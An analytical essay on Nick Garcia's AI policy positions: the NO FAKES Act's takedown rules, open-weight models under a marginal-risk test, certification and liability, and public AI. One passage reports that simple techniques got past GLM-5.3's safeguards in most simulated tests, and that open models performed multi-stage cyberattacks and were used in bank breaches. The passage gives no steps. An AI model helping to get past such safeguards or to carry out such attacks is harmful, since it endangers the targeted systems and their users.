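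By February 2026 Garcia opposed the leading bill, the NO FAKES Act. His employer, Public Knowledge, had already joined the Center for Democracy and Technology and others in warning senators that the bill would harm free expression, as it announced in *Letter to Senate Judiciary on NO FAKES Act* (2025). Hogg and Garcia objected mainly that people would abuse the bill's takedown system to remove authentic material, and that the bill would turn everyone's identity into property for the entertainment industry to license.

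Hogg and Garcia based their argument about takedowns on experience with the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which protects platforms from liability for users' infringements if the platforms remove material when a copyright owner complains. Universal Music used the law against a 29-second home video of a toddler dancing to a Prince song. A record label used it to remove a lecture by the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig that included short music clips. These cases show that abuse happens, though not how often. Hogg and Garcia expected a likeness law to be worse because anyone could complain, not only copyright owners.

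They were writing about the 2025 version. Senators introduced a revised bill in May 2026, and its sponsors, Chris Coons and Marsha Blackburn, then proposed replacement text in the U.S. Senate's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2026). To keep its protection from liability under this text, a platform that receives a valid complaint must remove the material as soon as feasible. Platforms built around user uploads must also remove matching copies that people post later. The text exempts news, commentary, satire, parody and many documentary uses, unless the replica shows sexually explicit conduct.

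The 2026 version lets uploaders contest a removal, but makes this much harder than complaining. Someone whose likeness is at issue can complain with an electronic signature and a statement of good faith. According to *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*, a summary by the law firm Manatt, the uploader must sign in front of a notary, give an address and telephone number, and make a statement under penalty of perjury. Under the replacement text, the platform sends the complainant a copy of the uploader's challenge, so an anonymous satirist would have to reveal their identity. The platform may then restore the material, but only after 14 days, and not if the complainant sues.

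The penalties also encourage removal. A platform risks $25,000 per work if it has made a good-faith effort to follow the rules, and up to $750,000 if it has not. NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies, argues that this gap will make platforms remove too much. The text limits a platform to paying actual damages if it reasonably believed that something wasn't a digital replica, but has no similar rule for a platform that reasonably believed a replica was satire.

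As a safeguard against false complaints, anyone who knowingly misrepresents the facts owes at least $25,000 per notice, and failing to consider the exemptions in good faith counts as a knowing misrepresentation. It took a federal appeals court, in the toddler case, to establish that copyright owners must consider fair use before complaining. Still, someone whose video is taken down would have to sue to collect, so Hogg and Garcia's concern about takedowns remains a strong one.

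They were less accurate about the property right. They wrote that the "bulk of the law" creates the right and the rules for licensing it, but these take up only about 11 of the replacement text's 51 pages. Most of the rest concerns liability, takedowns and lawsuits. They also objected to 10-year licences for everyone, but 10 years is the maximum for a living adult, and the licence must describe the intended uses. Licences for children last at most five years, end when the child turns 18 and need a court's approval. PolicyRisk's *NO FAKES Act of 2025* lists the same limits in the earlier bill, so they were not added in response to the article.

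Other provisions support their view that the bill suits the entertainment industry. A record label with an exclusive contract can sue over a replica of its artist. After a person's death, the right lasts ten years and is renewable for up to seventy if the owner keeps using the voice or likeness publicly. Keeping an old recording on sale is enough to qualify. Replicas made under a licence can stay in use after the licence expires.

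Garcia's opposition mostly follows from what he and Rose wrote in 2023. They warned then about platform liability, which is the bill's weakest point. The bill now addresses some of their other worries. People cannot transfer the right outright during their lifetime, and the replacement text protects makers of purely coincidental lookalikes unless the person is publicly known and their likeness has commercial value. But Garcia's position has changed in one respect. In 2023 he and Rose thought existing law left most people unprotected and saw promise in a federal right of publicity, which people can usually license. In 2026 he and Hogg objected to a licensable right in itself and said long-standing common law already covers privacy and impersonation. They called for "targeted solutions" to deepfakes but didn't describe any.

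Supporters say ordinary people need the bill. *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act*, from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, gives the example of a Baltimore high school athletic director who faked a recording of the principal making racist remarks. Police arrested the director under existing law, but a criminal charge does not take a recording offline, and a takedown right could. The RIAA (2026) says supporters include AI developers, labour unions and child safety groups, so the bill has support well beyond the entertainment industry.

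The bill has come close to passing the Senate. The Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 18 June 2026, according to RIAA's *Unanimous Senate Action Advances NO FAKES Act* (2026). That month, the administration was offering to support it and other online safety bills in exchange for blocking state AI laws (Stan, *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*, 2026). On 30 September, Blackburn asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, which any senator can prevent. Ted Cruz, who had voted for it in committee, objected on free speech grounds, including the risk to satire, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). Coons called it the "most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is". If Congress does not pass it before its current term ends in January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

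## Why does he defend open models, and what does he want from public AI?

Garcia's fear that licensing would leave AI to a few large companies also explains much of his support for open models. His fullest defence of them is a public comment dated 27 March 2024, which he wrote with John Bergmayer and Elise Phillips. They filed it in Public Knowledge's name with the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that advises the president on communications policy. The NTIA was collecting views on the risks and benefits of powerful open-weight models for a study President Biden had ordered.

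### The marginal risk test

Garcia and colleagues wanted regulators to judge open models by their marginal risk, the risk they add beyond that of closed models and existing technologies. Their example was disinformation. Someone could modify an open model to produce it, but people can already make convincing fakes with Photoshop or a closed model. If the open model makes this only slightly easier, restricting it would prevent little harm and give up whatever good the model does.

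The test is sensible, but they worked through only one risk, disinformation, and gave it one paragraph. They then wrote that open models "generally present only marginal risks", as if "marginal" meant small. In the test it means additional, and an additional risk can be large.

They also objected to the government's term "dual-use". A program that patches software flaws needs nearly the same abilities as one that exploits them, so its developer knows where the danger is and can design around it. A general-purpose model can do harm because of the same skill with language and code that makes it useful. Garcia and colleagues worried that strict rules for such models would mostly burden legitimate users. In some cases, they thought, government should pursue the people who misuse a model rather than its developer.

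### Competition, scrutiny and freeware

Few companies have enough computing power to train a leading model from scratch. An open model lets a newcomer adapt what someone else has built. Garcia and colleagues compared this to a 1956 antitrust settlement that required the Bell System to license 7,820 patents free of charge. The companies that built on those patents were mostly small and young.

But the settlement also barred Bell from every industry except telecommunications, and releasing weights doesn't restrict large AI companies in a similar way. They can also use open models, and they still own the data centres. The comment's notes cite research finding that compulsory licensing is ineffective where a dominant firm has other ways to shut out rivals. So the precedent suggests that open weights help competition but may not be enough without cheaper computing power, which Garcia also wants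 government to provide.

The other main benefit they claimed was that researchers, journalists and regulators can test an open model for bias or security flaws without asking the company that made it. However, Garcia and colleagues pointed out that weights alone are like freeware, which people can download and run without seeing its source code. They thought real openness also requires the training code, documentation of the model's design, and the training data or detailed information about it, which Garcia had already called for on behalf of creators. This is one of the best points in the comment, and it means that many models described as open are harder to scrutinize than the word suggests.

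Garcia and colleagues wanted the owners of closed systems to have "additional responsibilities and oversight" because outsiders can't inspect those systems. That makes sense for hidden bias or errors, but less sense for deliberate misuse, since a company that runs its own model can watch for abuse and cut off abusers, which a developer can't do after giving away the weights.

### Certification and liability

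American courts mostly let software companies disclaim liability in their licence terms, while makers of power tools usually can't. Garcia and colleagues thought AI developers should face a higher standard than other software companies, because a faulty model might crash a car or recommend the wrong treatment. But open models rely on a community of outsiders to find and fix problems, which makes it harder to decide who should pay when something goes wrong.

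They proposed optional certification. A developer could submit an open model for testing before release. If the model passed, the law would treat the developer as having met its duty of care and apply lenient rules like those for ordinary software. A developer that skipped certification could still release the model, but would be strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable harms, meaning that an injured person wouldn't have to prove carelessness.

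In an invented example, a three-person company releases a free open-weight model that suggests drug doses. A clinic uses it, the suggested dose is far too high for a patient with kidney disease, and the patient suffers $2 million in harm.

If the company had the model certified, it has met its duty of care and can probably rely on the disclaimer in its licence. The patient would have to seek compensation from the clinic, which Garcia and colleagues would expect to vet any model it uses. If the company skipped certification, the patient only has to show that the model's advice caused the injury and that such an injury was reasonably foreseeable. A harmful dose is an obvious risk of a dosing model, so the company would probably owe the $2 million.

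Certification is worth buying only if it costs less than the company expects to lose without it. If the company puts the chance of such a claim at 5%, its expected loss is $100,000, so it would pay $50,000 for certification but not $500,000. If it has only $200,000 in assets, it can't lose more than that, so its expected loss falls to $10,000. Strict liability therefore gives the smallest developers the least reason to certify and leaves their victims with the least compensation.

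Garcia and colleagues did not say who would run the tests, who would pay, what a model would have to do to pass, or whether a certificate would cover versions that other people had modified. They cited medicines as a successful example of testing and later monitoring, and they expected certificates to need periodic renewal. But a regulator can take a dangerous drug off the market, whereas if a model failed at renewal, nobody could take back the weights that people had already downloaded.

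It is also unclear how strict liability would apply to misuse. Developers can foresee that someone will misuse a capable general-purpose model. If they must pay for the harm, few small developers could risk releasing a model without a certificate, which is the kind of burden on general-purpose tools that Garcia and colleagues had argued against. If they don't have to pay, the proposal gives them little reason to prevent misuse.

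### The NTIA's answer

NTIA received 332 comments and published its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, in July 2024. It found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions on open weights were justified or that they never would be. It recommended that the government collect evidence, track how far open models lag behind closed ones, and prepare to act if the risks grew.

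Garcia welcomed the report in a Public Knowledge statement. He called its recommendation to preserve openness "an important policy landmark" and said the report correctly found that many arguments for restrictions lacked concrete evidence. This was fair, but it left out the other half of the finding. Public Knowledge's summary said the NTIA wanted government to monitor risks without restricting the release of weights, although the NTIA had listed access restrictions among the steps government might take later. Garcia did praise the monitoring plan and said a flexible approach would let government adapt to new risks.

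NTIA had also used the marginal risk test, with more care than Garcia and colleagues. It compared future open models with closed models, with other technologies, and with open weights already in circulation. It warned that the existence of one unsafe system doesn't make it wise to release another. It also acknowledged that anyone who waits for evidence of a serious risk might get it only after a model is released, too late to restrict that model. It gave the example of Mistral AI, which published a model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls. Garcia and colleagues had not discussed the permanence of a release.

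### What open models can do now

The evidence on hacking has changed a lot since 2024. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model that could find software flaws and build working attacks on its own. The company gave it only to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Five months later, GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu, was also strong at this kind of work.

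Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, reported that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in Anthropic's simulated tests. The same attacks failed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic sells closed models and benefits from this comparison, but others also found GLM-5.3 unusually capable. The US government's AI testing centre called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), the security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the firm's best result for an openly available model.

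This looks like a substantial marginal risk by Garcia's own test. Stronger closed models exist, but they are not much of an alternative for a criminal if they refuse to help or are available only to vetted defenders. GLM-5.3 adds risk because anyone can use it without restrictions. Defenders can use it too, as Fasano and colleagues acknowledge, so the net effect depends partly on whether defenders fix flaws faster than attackers find them.

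Open models lag behind closed ones, which gives defenders some time. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Barry estimates that GLM-5.3 performs about as well as the best closed models did six or seven months earlier. This lag is a good argument for releasing the most dangerous capabilities to defenders first, and a reason to worry if it shrinks.

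There is less evidence about actual misuse. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China published a joint report on Chinese open-weight models. It cited public reports of breaches at several large South Korean banks that autumn. According to those reports, the attacker used an open-source security-testing tool running on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. This shows that criminals use open models, but it doesn't show that the attacker needed one.

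The committees' Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, were mainly worried about dependence on China. They found that American companies, including Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, were adopting Chinese models because the models are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best American ones. They warned that companies can adapt and rename a model until it is hard to trace, and that ordinary tests may miss differences in how it behaves. They also wrote that Chinese models are no longer safely six months behind in areas such as cybersecurity, which seems to conflict with Barry's estimate.

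Much of this supports what Garcia and colleagues wrote in 2024. Open models did make advanced AI cheaper for smaller companies, although here the benefit went mostly to companies that use models, not to new American developers. The concern about hidden behaviour fits their comparison with freeware, since a user can't learn from the weights alone how the developer trained the model. Restricting American weights would not have stopped Zhipu. The chairmen instead recommended an American open-weight initiative and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, as Smalley reported in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026). Congress was also considering a bill to promote American open-source models, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

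Mainstream opinion in Washington is now closer to Garcia's support for openness, but because of national rivalry, which he did not emphasise in 2024. His view that the risks are small now looks weaker. The certification proposal could help with American models, because a serious test would probably catch a model with weak safeguards. It would do much less about a foreign developer that American courts can't easily reach.

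### Public AI

The chairmen's report also describes a weakness of open models from private companies. Some newer Chinese licences require certain big companies to make separate agreements with the developer, and the chairmen cited reports that Beijing had considered limiting foreign access to its best models. People can keep the weights they already have, but they have no guarantee of getting the next version. Garcia proposes public AI as a way to address this dependence.

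In summer 2023 he discussed the idea with Joshua Tan of Metagov and SJ Klein of the Concordance Project at DWeb Camp, a California gathering for people who work on the decentralised web. According to Aspen Digital's *Two Years of Public AI* (2025), this was the start of the Public AI Network, which had over 350 members two years later. The network released its white paper, *Public AI*, in August 2024 for an event at the Library of Congress. The Public AI Network (2024) lists Garcia as one of eight collaborators and says the paper does not represent their institutions' views. The paper is therefore evidence of what Garcia supports, but not of Public Knowledge's position.

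The eight collaborators thought regulation could slow companies down but not steer the technology towards what the public wants, so they wanted the public to build some of it. They defined public AI by three features. Public access means everyone can use essential AI tools for free or at cost. Public accountability means the public has ultimate control over what developers build. The third, permanent public goods, means funding and ownership keep the system public, so no company can later close it off or raise the price.

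Open weights don't guarantee any of these, because someone still has to pay for the computers that run the model. The paper cites GPT-SW3, a Swedish public model. Builders without public computing power have to release their models openly for people to use them, and then depend on outside funding while private hosting companies earn money from their work.

The collaborators proposed three kinds of investment:

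- Horizontal platforms are shared building blocks, such as computing power, datasets and models, that researchers and small companies can use to make their own systems.
- Vertical platforms are complete public services that compete with companies like OpenAI, much as the US Postal Service competes with private carriers. The paper listed none in existence.
- New public goods are tools for problems that markets neglect, such as a free medical adviser or a tutor.

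The first kind is the most developed. Singapore has built models for Southeast Asian languages, and California passed a law in September 2025 to set up a public computing service called CalCompute. A vertical platform would be much harder to build. The paper compares its startup cost to that of a traditional public utility but doesn't give an estimate.

Accountability is the vaguest of the three features. The paper suggests regulators, citizens' assemblies and data trusts but doesn't specify which should decide when they disagree. Accountability also conflicts with openness in one respect. The collaborators suggested that a public model might have guardrails against disinformation, but if its builders release the weights, anyone with some technical skill can remove the guardrails.

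### The library pilot

A smaller experiment is the Public AI Libraries Project, which offers libraries and schools shared access to a bundle of AI tools, including chatbots, programming environments and software for making images, music and video. Patrons use the tools at a library workstation, and the library provides access much as it does to a subscription database. The organisers invite libraries to join a pilot, but their page gives no results or participation figures. The team it lists includes "Nick", "Josh" and "SJ", which are also the first names of the network's three founders. Nick is probably Garcia, though the page gives no surnames.

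The design mainly tests public access. Sharing a subscription saves people money, but it doesn't give them control over the tools or guarantee that the tools will last. The page doesn't name the tools' makers.

### What he asked the Trump administration for

In *Request for Information on the Development of an AI Action Plan*, Garcia (2025) argued for openness and public AI to the new administration. He sent the comment on 15 March 2025 in his own name as Senior Policy Counsel, but wrote it on behalf of Public Knowledge. He suggested that government reward companies with tax breaks, grants or public praise if they help open-source projects or open up part of their own technology. He also wanted government and universities to use open-source AI.

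Garcia no longer mentioned the strict liability or heavier duties for closed systems raised in the 2024 comment. He wanted voluntary standards for transparency, though he said audits and certifications should be enforceable. He may have been adapting to an administration that wanted fewer rules, since he presented openness as a route to American dominance in AI.

On public AI he asked for three investments:

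- Public computing centres at agencies, universities and national laboratories, and perhaps local ones at schools and libraries. He supported the CREATE AI Act as a starting point for researchers, and wanted pilots that would also serve small businesses and individuals.
- Public datasets, with a larger role for the Library of Congress.
- Models that government builds and owns, and can release for anyone to use.

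He compared these to rural electrification and the interstate highways. He cited the internet as a warning, because government helped create it before private companies took over much of its physical network. He blamed that for slow, expensive broadband, which he had worked on before AI. The comparison has limits. A highway stays useful for decades, but a leading AI model can fall behind in months, so government would have to keep paying for new models.

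### Can government hire the people?

Garcia argued that building models would also give government a skilled workforce that could manage and regulate AI, including, presumably, the expert regulator he had called for in 2023. The most direct objection comes from Glenn Lockwood, who works in AI infrastructure and has experience of government supercomputing. His *A critique of the call for public AI* responded to a different paper, *The National Security Case for Public AI*, which the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator published in September 2024. Lockwood dismissed the idea of a "more affordable mission-driven staff" as absurd. In his view, government can't solve the problem just by spending more, because the people it trains will leave when companies offer better pay. He thought it would also need a clear mission and a culture that supports its best people.

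The objection applies to Garcia's comment too, since he also expects public projects to build expertise and does not explain how they would keep it. Neither he nor the network is known to have replied. The white paper, published before Lockwood's critique, treats some turnover as a benefit because people who leave would carry public-interest standards into companies and regulators. That benefit depends on enough experts joining in the first place.

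Garcia's plan is also less open to criticism than the Vanderbilt one because he wanted to put much of the work in national laboratories and universities. Lockwood thinks government already builds advanced computing systems well through partnerships, such as the national laboratories that contractors run for the Department of Energy. National laboratories and universities can often pay more than a federal agency, but they would still struggle to match the leading AI companies. Garcia's proposals for shared computing power and data therefore look more achievable than a public model that competes with the best private ones.
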